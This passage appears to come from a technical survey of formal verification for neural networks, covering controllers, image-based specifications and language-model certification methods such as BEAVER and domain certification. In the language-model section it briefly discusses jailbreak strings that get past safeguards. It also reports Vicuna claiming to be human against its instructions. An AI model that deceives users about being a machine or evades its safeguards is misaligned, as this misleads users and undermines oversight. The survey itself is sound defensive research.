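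The method accepts every formula but cannot prove or disprove all of them. For "always" without a deadline, it relies on the invariant searches described earlier. It can prove "eventually" only by showing that every run reaches the goal within some number of steps, and it does not search for ranking functions. Such a proof implies liveness, but the claim the solver checks has a deadline and is therefore a safety property. If a system always reaches its goal but no single deadline holds for all starting states, the method cannot prove that it does.

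Besides the lunar lander mentioned earlier, Hosseini and colleagues tested three systems with recurrent controllers:

| System | Requirement | Search limit | Units in recurrent layers | Run time | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | The pole always stays within a given angle and the cart near the centre | 9 steps | 16, 32, or two layers of 16 | 2 to 7,571 seconds, with two timeouts | Safety for unlimited time |
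| Pendulum | The pendulum eventually comes close to upright | 20 steps | 10, 20, or two layers of 10 | Up to 8,626 seconds, with several timeouts | Liveness, through a deadline |
| Two or four agents moving between landmarks | One agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning to one | Time bounds up to 9 | Two layers of 8 per agent | Grows almost exponentially with the time bound | Time-bounded safety |

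On the cart-pole, the controller with 16 units failed at every angle limit, and the method took less than three seconds to show each failure. For the controller with two layers of 16, it found proofs for all four limits in less than 12 seconds each. More units don't always make verification harder, because a well-behaved controller can have a simple invariant.

For the controller with 32 units, the method proved the strictest limit, π/40 radians (4.5 degrees), in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds on two looser ones. Proving the strictest limit also proves the looser ones, so a user who tried a looser limit first could have waited hours for an answer available in under a minute.

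The cart-pole formula also appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it sets an upper limit on the pole's angle but no lower limit, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it. The formula was presumably meant to limit the absolute value of the angle.

All these environments involve trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise linear approximations. They note that such approximations can be as precise as needed. But even a small error can accumulate over an unlimited number of steps, so a proof that the pole stays up forever in the approximate model applies to the original only if the model also accounts for the remaining error.

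The experiments with several agents come closest to the requirements people might give a team of robots. Hosseini and colleagues call "always eventually reaches a landmark" a liveness property, which it would be without time bounds. But in the version they tested, "always" and "eventually" each have a bound of at most nine steps, so a finite run can refute the property.

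## Properties stated in terms of what an image shows

Most of the controllers discussed so far receive the system's state as a few numbers. Cars and aircraft often have to steer from camera images instead, so people state requirements in terms of what the camera shows, for example "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake". The postcondition is easy to write because braking is an output of the network, but the precondition is much harder because the network receives only pixels.

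Bounds on individual pixels can't define the set of images that show a figure on a road. Suppose one image shows a black figure on a white road, and another shows the same scene with the colours reversed. The smallest box containing both images lets every pixel take any value from black to white, so it contains every possible image, including an empty road. Bounds on weighted sums of pixels don't help if an image must satisfy all of them, because the resulting set always contains the average of any two of its members. The average of these two images is a uniform grey, which shows no figure.

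A formula could list every image that shows a pedestrian, joined by "or"s, because there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. But this is an extreme case of the embedding gap, since somebody would have to decide which images belong in the list, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible greyscale images of just 8 by 16 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

Researchers have tried to replace the missing formula for what an image shows with a second network, an image generator, a geometric model of the camera, or a vision-language model. Each makes the property precise enough for a verifier to check, but people then have to trust the replacement too.

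### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a trained network define the concept. Their example is a stop sign. Let f be the network that drives the car, and let g be a separate network, called a specification network, that outputs "yes" if an image shows a stop sign. The property is

for all x: g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate

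This is a formula over pixels after all, but it came from training, and it contains all of g's weights.

To check the property, the verifier represents every unit of both networks as a variable, with a constraint that ties its value to the previous layer. Both networks share pixel variables. The verifier then searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If no such image exists, the property holds. (The paper's theorem, as printed, reverses this condition.) Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou without substantially changing its core. They mainly had to let it read several networks at once and report counterexamples that involve more than one.

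Their experiments used handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with three properties:

| Property | Traffic signs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises a class, f assigns that label | Proofs for all networks | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| On familiar-looking images, f is confident in its label | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g produce nearly equal outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

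The first property is a simplified version of the stop-sign requirement. The networks were tiny. For traffic signs, the images had 16 by 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 units, and g had three of 5 units. The proofs make up 50 of the 2,200 tasks the paper counts. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and they believe the traffic-sign networks satisfied the first one because of the low image resolution.

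Another possible explanation is that g never outputs "yes", in which case the property holds trivially. A detector for one type of sign among many can be right on most images by always outputting "no", and Xie and colleagues don't report how accurate their specification networks were.

In the second property, g is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces images like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the property applies only to images that g changes by at most ε. The counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show for this property resemble the training data. Without the autoencoder, the verifier's counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit.

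The main objection is that the proof concerns g's output, which may be wrong about stop signs. If g misses a sign that is half hidden by a tree, the property does not require the car to brake there. If g outputs "yes" for some pattern of noise, the property requires the car to brake for it, and the verifier may report a counterexample that doesn't matter. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. Different data makes shared errors less likely, but the proof cannot detect any that remain. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply specification networks.

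Suppose g recognises 98% of the stop signs that a car encounters. A proof that f brakes whenever g outputs "yes" then guarantees that f brakes for at least 98% of them. But measuring the 98% takes labelled images, and running f on the same images would measure its success rate directly. The proof is more valuable if a regulator has tested g far more thoroughly than a manufacturer could test its own network. Even then, if g runs fast enough, the manufacturer could install g in the car and make the car brake whenever g outputs "yes", which makes the property true by design.

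### Generating images from a few variables

A generative network takes an aircraft's position, such as two metres left of the centre line, and produces images that show the aircraft there, rather than deciding which images do.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used this idea to verify a controller for a taxiing aircraft. A camera on the wing of a Cessna films the runway, and the controller uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

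The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which represent other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Its output is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, the format that the controller accepts. Joining the two networks end to end gives one network with four inputs instead of 128. The verification then has four steps:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
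2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all positions and headings in it and all permitted values of the latent variables.
3. Use the aircraft's equations of motion to find which cells it could enter next.
4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway, then repeatedly mark every cell from which the aircraft could enter a marked one.

The aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts in an unmarked cell. This method would be infeasible with pixels as inputs, because just halving the range of each of the 128 pixels would already give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells.

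Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft points outwards, probably because the aircraft has no time to turn. They also followed all runs that start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centre line and stopped changing. That region is an invariant, so the aircraft stays in it from then on.

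These guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. To measure how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce to each of the 10,000 training images. For the generator they chose, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator, trained by a different method, seemed to produce only views between the centre-line dashes. A proof based on it would have left out large parts of the runway, and the verifier's output would not have shown this.

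This check is limited to the training images, which come from a flight simulator and show one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work. Even a close match does not guarantee that the controller reacts the same way to the real image and the generated one. Guaranteeing this would require a robustness proof around the generated images, which they also leave to future work.

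Making the proof feasible required further choices. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers each, compared with 128 after reduction. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a simpler network trained to imitate it, because most verifiers cannot handle the original design. After seeing initial verification results, they narrowed the range of the latent variables from −1 to 1 down to −0.8 to 0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. The reason is sensible, and their measure of coverage hardly changed, but they partly decided what the theorem covers after seeing where it was hard to prove.

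In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use a similar construction for driving. They train one network to compress simulated camera images into latent variables and another, the decoder, to reconstruct the images. They then group the latent points by the control action for each image and enclose each group in a flat-sided region. One requirement is that the controller steers left for every image the decoder produces from the left-turn region. The region thus defines what counts as a left-turn image. It also covers the space between recorded examples, so it may include images that call for a different action.

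### Generators in the verification competition

Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition include a generator. The linearizenn benchmark, which compares a taxiing controller with a linear model, uses the merged network of Katz and colleagues. The table gives the best results that Ladner and colleagues report for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What varies | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
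| linearizenn | Aircraft's position and heading, two latent variables | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| cgan | Distance to a vehicle, four latent variables | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| dist_shift | Shear of a handwritten digit | 64 | 8 | 0 |

In dist_shift, a generator takes a fixed image of a digit and a description of the shear, and produces the slanted digit for a classifier to label. The description can vary within a ball around an average shear, which another network computes for that image. Pixel balls are badly suited to this kind of change because slanting a digit moves the edges of its strokes and turns some pixels from black to white. A pixel ball that contains the slanted digit may therefore need an ε close to 1, and would then contain almost every image.

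In cgan, one network draws a vehicle and another estimates its distance. Each instance allows a small range of requested distances and requires the estimate to lie in a slightly larger range with the same centre. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier has only five input variables to consider. A counterexample shows that the two networks disagree, but not whether the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged it.

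The same design could express the requirement about pedestrians. Suppose a generator G draws a pedestrian at distance d, with latent variables z for clothing, posture and background. The requirement becomes

for all d ≤ 20 metres and all permitted z: f(G(d, z)) = brake

An existing verifier could accept this property as input, although the proof might be hard to find. The property does not cover any pedestrian that G cannot generate, such as a person carrying a ladder if the training images contained none.

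### Modelling the camera

If the objects in a scene stay fixed and only the camera moves, geometry can replace the trained generator. The metaroom benchmark does this for indoor objects with 20 possible labels. It uses maps of indoor scenes, each a dense set of points with known positions, to compute the picture from each camera position, keeping the nearest point wherever several fall on the same pixel.

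For each instance, the camera moves along one axis or turns about another by a tiny amount, such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. The proposers record each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. The verifier then has to show that every image within these bounds receives the correct label. Three tools proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for 6.

The certified movements are far too small to cover a robot's normal motion. Suppose a point is 2 metres in front of the camera and 0.5 metres to the side, and the camera has a focal length of 50 pixels. The point appears 50 × 0.5 / 2 = 12.5 pixels from the centre of the picture. If the camera moves forward 0.00001 metres, the point shifts by about 0.00006 pixels. To shift the point by a whole pixel, the camera would have to move about 15 centimetres, which a robot driving through a room does in a moment.

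Part of the difficulty is that the pixel bounds let each of the picture's 5,376 values vary independently, although a single number, the camera's position, determines them all. Suppose the edge of a dark door crosses two neighbouring pixels one after the other as the camera turns. The bounds then allow an image in which the second pixel has changed and the first has not, although no camera position produces it. Larger movements affect more pixels and allow more impossible images. This can cause false alarms, so any of the six counterexamples could be an image the camera can never take.

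A geometric model needs no training, and engineers can measure its errors. However, it applies only to the mapped scene, with its objects and lighting unchanged. Katz and colleagues noted that some methods rely on an exact geometric relation between a system's state and its camera image, which complicated real-world settings often lack. A map of one chair also does not define "chair", so the proof shows only that the network labels this chair correctly from nearby positions.

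### Describing the requirement in words

Vision-language models could let people specify a concept in words instead of training a detector for it. A model such as CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, so that an image's vector lies close to those of texts that describe it. A precondition could then require an image to be closer to "a pedestrian on the road" than to "an empty road". Suppose the two texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives the image a similarity of 0.8 to the first text and 0.6 to the second, so it counts as showing a pedestrian.

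This makes the vision-language model a specification network, so the earlier objection applies to it too. The model is also far larger than the networks that Xie and colleagues used. A verifier could avoid analysing the whole model by starting from the vectors and checking only the layers that follow. But the proof would then skip the step from pixels to vectors, where the model could fail to recognise a pedestrian.

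Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, use such models for a more limited purpose, to translate a request into an ordinary query. Their example is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The beak is in a different place in every photograph, so no fixed list of pixels can express this. Their method works on one photograph at a time:

1. A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the change, "occlude".
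2. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a description, draws a rectangle around the beak.
3. The user approves or rejects the rectangle.
4. A program writes a query that lets the pixels in the rectangle change and requires the label to stay the same.
5. An existing verifier answers the query.

Elboher and colleagues measured how well the method's outputs matched the user's intent by marking each one right or wrong by hand. They used photographs of 200 bird species and a table of credit applicants, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini as the language models.

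| Step | Bird photographs | Credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the object or attribute | 85–98% | 98% |
| Identify the change | 95–98% | 98–100% |
| Locate the object or attribute in the input | 23–55% | 100% |

For photographs, the location was wrong in at least 45% of cases, even with the best settings. At least one of the four settings found the right place in 83% of cases, but someone would have to recognise which one. In a table, each attribute has a fixed column, so locating it is trivial. Elboher and colleagues did not conduct a user study, and they don't state how many requests the percentages are based on.

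The approval step should catch many misplaced rectangles. But it checks only their location, so a user could approve a correctly placed rectangle without noticing that the language model had chosen the wrong change.

The translation can also change the meaning even when every step works as intended. The request about the beak is that the bird is classified correctly, but the query only requires the label to stay the same. The classifier is about 75% accurate, so for roughly a quarter of the photographs, a proof would show that covering the beak leaves a wrong label unchanged. In another example, a request about applicants "younger than 50" becomes the condition that age is at most 50, which includes people who are exactly 50.

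The resulting property is local robustness around one photograph, with changes confined to a rectangle. This helps people who can't write VNN-LIB, but the property doesn't define beaks in general, and each new photograph needs a new rectangle and a new proof. The experiments mainly assess the translation. Elboher and colleagues show a counterexample but don't report how many queries a verifier could settle.

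### What people have to trust besides the verifier

| Approach | Inputs that the proof covers | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Specification network | All images on which g outputs "yes" | g recognises the concept whenever it matters |
| Generator | All images that it can produce | It can produce the images that the camera will take, and matches them to the right states |
| Camera geometry | Views of one mapped scene from nearby positions | The map, the camera model and the pixel bounds |
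| Translation from words | Changes to part of one image | The language model and the detector choose what the user meant |

The geometric model is the easiest to trust, because it relies on a map of the scene and well-understood optics, but it covers the least. Only specification networks and generators can express a requirement about pedestrians in general, and both learn what counts as a pedestrian from training data. Engineers can estimate how often a specification network misses pedestrians, or how often a generator fails to reproduce a real image, by testing them on new images. So the guarantee about real pedestrians is statistical, even though the verifier proves its part of the argument.

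Mistakes that make a definition too broad are easier to notice than mistakes that make it too narrow. If g responds to noise, or a generator produces impossible runways, the verifier may fail to find a proof or may return a counterexample, and an engineer who looks at the image can see that the definition is wrong. If g misses pedestrians in dark clothing, or the generator never produces them, the proof becomes easier and the verifier's output doesn't reveal the problem. Restricting a generator's range to make a proof succeed, as Katz and colleagues did with the latent variables, therefore requires a separate check that the restriction hasn't excluded realistic images.

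## Formal properties of language models

Requirements on systems that handle text also depend on meaning. For example, European Union legislation requires a chatbot to disclose, when a user asks, that it is not human. Users can ask this in more ways than anyone can list.

The safenlp benchmark from the 2026 competition covers part of this requirement. It has two small classifiers, one that recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. A chatbot could use either classifier as a filter and give a fixed reply to the questions it recognises.

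Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), who proposed the benchmark in *NLP Verification*, also tested whether a language model could manage without a filter. They told Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot, to give a fixed reply to any question about what it was. It scored 55% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed questions and false alarms, and claimed to be human at least five times. Vicuna's results exclude about 40% of its answers, which came back empty because of technical errors. A small trained classifier scored 93% on F1.

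### Boxes around sentences

A verifier needs a set of numerical inputs, so the proposers turn each sentence into a box:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Produce variants of it by changing characters, changing words and asking Vicuna to rephrase it.
3. Use Sentence-BERT, a network that represents sentences as vectors, to represent each variant by 30 numbers. This representation is called an embedding.
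4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box.

If each vector had two numbers instead of 30, three variants might have the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.9). The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second. It also contains (0.6, 0.4), which is not the vector of any variant.

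The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. The version of Sentence-BERT that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million. The proof starts from the vectors Sentence-BERT produces, so it covers only the classifier.

The embedding gap is wide here because most points in a box do not correspond to any sentence. People also can't invert the embedding, so they can't list the questions that a successful proof covers. They can check whether a particular question falls in a box, but running the classifier on that question is just as easy, so the proof is useful mainly for questions that nobody has thought of yet.

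Casadio and colleagues estimated how many such questions the boxes contain by generating new variants and counting those that fell inside. They compared boxes drawn around variants with boxes that extend a distance ε from each sentence's vector.

| Dataset | Box | New variants inside the boxes | Boxes proved, best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about being a robot | ε = 0.005 | 2% | 98% |
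| | ε = 0.05 | 38% | 18% |
| | Around variants with changed words | 48% | 45% |
| Medical questions | ε = 0.005 | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| | ε = 0.05 | 28% | 63% |
| | Around rewritten sentences | 29% | 82% |

The smallest boxes were easy to verify but contained almost no new variants. Boxes around variants were better than ε-boxes of a similar volume, mainly because they were easier to verify.

### Sentences with a different meaning

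A box can also contain sentences that the classifier should not recognise, and the proof then guarantees the wrong label for them. Casadio and colleagues looked for such sentences by taking sentences from the opposite class, generating variants of them and checking whether any fell inside a box. In the worst experiment on the robot questions, three of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained at least one. None of the 989 boxes for medical questions did.

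The 0.09% figure probably understates the error rate. The number of misplaced sentences changes with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same, so the count seems to include only boxes for which the proof succeeded. In the worst experiment, the proof succeeded for about 22% of the boxes, so the error rate among them is closer to 0.4%. This is still low, and some of the errors come from doubtful labels. One misplaced sentence was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" Another was a question about whether a computer with feelings is a machine or a person, which is arguably close to the question the chatbot has to answer.

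Rephrasing can also change a sentence's meaning, which is a more serious problem. For example, Vicuna turned a message asking whether the chatbot was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions and judged that the original label no longer applied to 20% and 24% of them, though they often disagreed about which ones. For medical questions, the figures were 4% and 0%, but one annotator was unsure about another 26%.

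The box is drawn around these altered questions, so it contains them. The error measure does not count them, because it tests only variants of sentences from the opposite class. Casadio and colleagues tried removing variants whose vectors were too far from the original, but the worst result, with three bad boxes, came from the set with those variants removed. In a chatbot filter, such errors are mostly an inconvenience, because the chatbot gives its fixed reply to a harmless question. They would be dangerous if the proof were meant to show that a box contains only safe requests.

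### From classifiers to language models

Sentence-BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. The competition has a transformer benchmark, vit, but its two networks classify small photographs. Ladner and colleagues report that these networks have two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) analysed language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, at least 50,000 times as many as the vit networks.

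Transformers are hard to verify partly because of attention, which combines information from different parts of the input. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and bounds on such products quickly become loose. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x · x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1 and 1 because it treats the two factors as unrelated.

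A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In each forward pass, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The system then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next, so a useful property has to limit the probability of a harmful response.

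The size of the network is less of an obstacle when the prompt is fixed, because there is no range of inputs over which to bound the network's units. One forward pass gives the next-token probabilities, and multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of that response. The difficulty is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ sequences of 32 tokens.

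### Sampling prompts

Statistical certification avoids this problem by sampling. Its property consists of a program that generates random prompts and a check on each response. The certificate is a confidence interval for the probability that the check fails.

*Lumos* (2025) includes a medical example. The program picks a drug at random from a medical database, along with one disease that it treats and one for which it is unsafe. It then gives the model a question with four choices about which drug meets both criteria. The certificate uses 1,000 such questions and a confidence level of 95%.

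The interval usually comes from the Clopper–Pearson method. If k of n samples fail, its lower end is the failure rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability. With no failures, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This gives an upper limit of 7.1% for 50 samples, 1.8% for 200 and 0.37% for 1,000.

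The same method works for properties that compare responses. A model shows counterfactual bias if changing only a detail such as a person's gender changes its response in a prejudiced way. Each sample is a group of prompts that differ only in that detail, and the check compares the responses. Chaudhary and colleagues certified bias statistically in 2024, and *Lumos* also includes a description for certifying counterfactual bias. The absence of counterfactual bias is a hyperproperty, like the fairness of a loan classifier, but this method doesn't require analysing two copies of the network.

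As with sampling for small networks, the certificate holds only for the chosen distribution, whereas a proof would cover all inputs. Attackers don't have to draw their prompts from that distribution. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* that attackers can share strings of characters that defeat a model's safeguards when added to a wide range of prompts. The program that generates the test prompts may never produce such a string.

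### Bounding the probability of a violation

Wadhwa and colleagues developed BEAVER, a verifier that bounds the probability of an acceptable response to one prompt without random sampling. It works much like the branch-and-bound method for small networks described earlier, but it splits the set of possible responses instead of a box of inputs. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text and runs the model once to find every possible continuation. When a response is complete, a program checks whether it is acceptable.

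For example, suppose a clinic's chatbot must not confirm that somebody is a patient. A user asks whether a certain person is one.

| Forward pass | What the verifier finds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first word is "No" (60%), "Yes" (30%) or something else (10%) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | After "No", the response ends 90% of the time, which is acceptable | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | After "Yes", the response ends 80% of the time, which is a violation | 0.54 | 0.76 |

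The lower bound is the total probability of the acceptable responses found so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violations found. The remaining 22% is the probability of text that the verifier has not resolved. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that a verifier that always expands the most probable text next needs the fewest possible forward passes to resolve everything above a given probability.

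A prompt is considered risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, and safe otherwise. The example prompt is risky because the upper bound on this probability is 0.76. In the experiments, the checking program looked for insecure code, toxic language or one of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. Each task used 300 prompts, combining ordinary requests with instructions meant to defeat a model's safeguards.

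| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. The results are sound, and the models are far larger than any in the verification competition, but the guarantee is much narrower. Responses stop after 16 or 32 tokens, so a violation in the second paragraph would go unnoticed. "Safe" still allows a violation in one response out of ten. The method is also poorly suited to rare violations, because it leaves a large share of the responses unresolved. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average lower and upper bounds were 0.684 and 0.908.

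Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity as a sampling-based verifier. That verifier is a weak baseline because it only adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it has seen. A toxic answer can take thousands of forms, each very unlikely, so the total grows slowly. An ordinary confidence interval needs far fewer samples. If ten random responses are all toxic, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a violation rate above 69% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's advantage over such an interval is that an unlucky sample cannot make its answer wrong.

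Wadhwa and colleagues also combined the two methods, verifying randomly chosen prompts to estimate what share of the prompts in a distribution are risky. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task are risky, with 95% confidence. Their introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results go as low as 14% for toxicity. Since the prompts contain deliberate attacks, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

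BEAVER can also test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models, then bounded the probability of a violation in the answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so checking the reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the final code. On toxicity, when the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, the answer was risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases.

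Other researchers have sought bounds that are useful when violations are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that steers generation towards harmful text to find a better lower bound on its probability. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero for well-trained models, because none of the samples is harmful. A positive lower bound proves that a model can produce harmful text, but lower bounds cannot prove that a model is safe.

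*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) verifies requirements written in a probabilistic temporal logic, which can describe how a text develops. To keep the number of texts manageable, it considers only the most likely tokens at each step, so its result applies to a model restricted to those tokens. A deployed chatbot that can choose from the full vocabulary may produce a violation that the analysis left out. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so its result still covers the full model.

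### A bound for every prompt

Emde and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks not yet invented. They do this by changing the system instead of analysing the language model. Their method, VALID, is meant to keep a chatbot on topic. It uses a second, smaller language model, called the guide, which is trained only on text about that topic and does not receive the prompt as input.

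The main model L proposes a response y to a prompt x. The system accepts it if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where G(y) is the probability that the guide gives the response, N is its length in tokens and k is a constant. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer.

The proof is short. If the system can accept a response at all, the main model proposes it with a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on each try. With T tries, the probability that the system gives this response is at most

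T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt does not appear in this formula, so no prompt can raise the limit.

For example, suppose a medical chatbot has k = 3 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token of a ten-token response about tax fraud a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻²⁰ and the limit is about 10⁻¹¹. For a ten-token medical response with a probability of 0.25 per token, the limit is 1,024, which does not restrict the response because a probability cannot exceed 1.

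The guarantee limits the probability of each exact wording separately. There may be a trillion ways to write ten tokens about tax fraud, and a trillion limits of 10⁻¹¹ add up to 10, which is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the total probability of such responses. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all the forbidden responses or describe the set precisely, so they check the limit on a finite collection of examples.

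One of their examples seems to overlook this. They suggest that a service receiving ten requests per second could limit off-topic responses from such a collection to about one a year by capping the probability of each response at 10⁻⁹. But if the collection contains 1,000 responses, their combined probability could be a thousand times as high, which would allow about 300 a year.

The guide also defines what counts as on topic, much as a second network defined "stop sign" in the work on images. An on-topic answer may still be dangerous, such as harmful medical advice from a medical chatbot. The guarantee is lost if someone obtains the main model and runs it without the guide.

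### Requirements as broad as "causes no harm"

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are only as good as the checking program. For toxicity, that program is itself a trained classifier, and only a score of at least 0.5 counts as a violation, so an insult that scores 0.4 is treated as acceptable.

A better classifier would not solve the whole problem, because harm often depends on facts outside the text. If a user asks whether it is safe to take some painkillers with a glass of wine, the answer "yes" could be harmless for one combination of drug, dose and patient but dangerous for another.

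Dalrymple and colleagues proposed making such facts part of the proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The British research agency ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

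Closed-loop proofs already use a world model and a specification. In the analysis of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the equations of motion are the world model and the minimum distance of 500 feet is the specification. For the question about painkillers, the world model would have to describe how drugs and alcohol affect different people and what users do with the advice.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that safety proofs apply to a model of the physical world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough. The collision-avoidance analysis supports his first point, since its proofs assume that the intruding aircraft flies in a straight line and the sensors are perfect.

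A world model doesn't have to be exact, however. Like an over-approximation, it can allow for everything that might plausibly happen. This works well if the possibilities are limited, as they are for an aircraft with a known maximum turn rate. But if the model allows any mention of painkillers to lead to an overdose, a refusal is the only answer a verifier can prove safe.

Even a perfect world model would not determine which effects are acceptable. People could list forbidden outcomes precisely, but the list would be incomplete. For example, a rule against advice that leads to an overdose would still allow a chatbot to talk patients out of taking medicine they need. A trained network could judge outcomes instead, or a language model could translate people's wishes into formulas. People would then have to trust those models, as with requirements about images.
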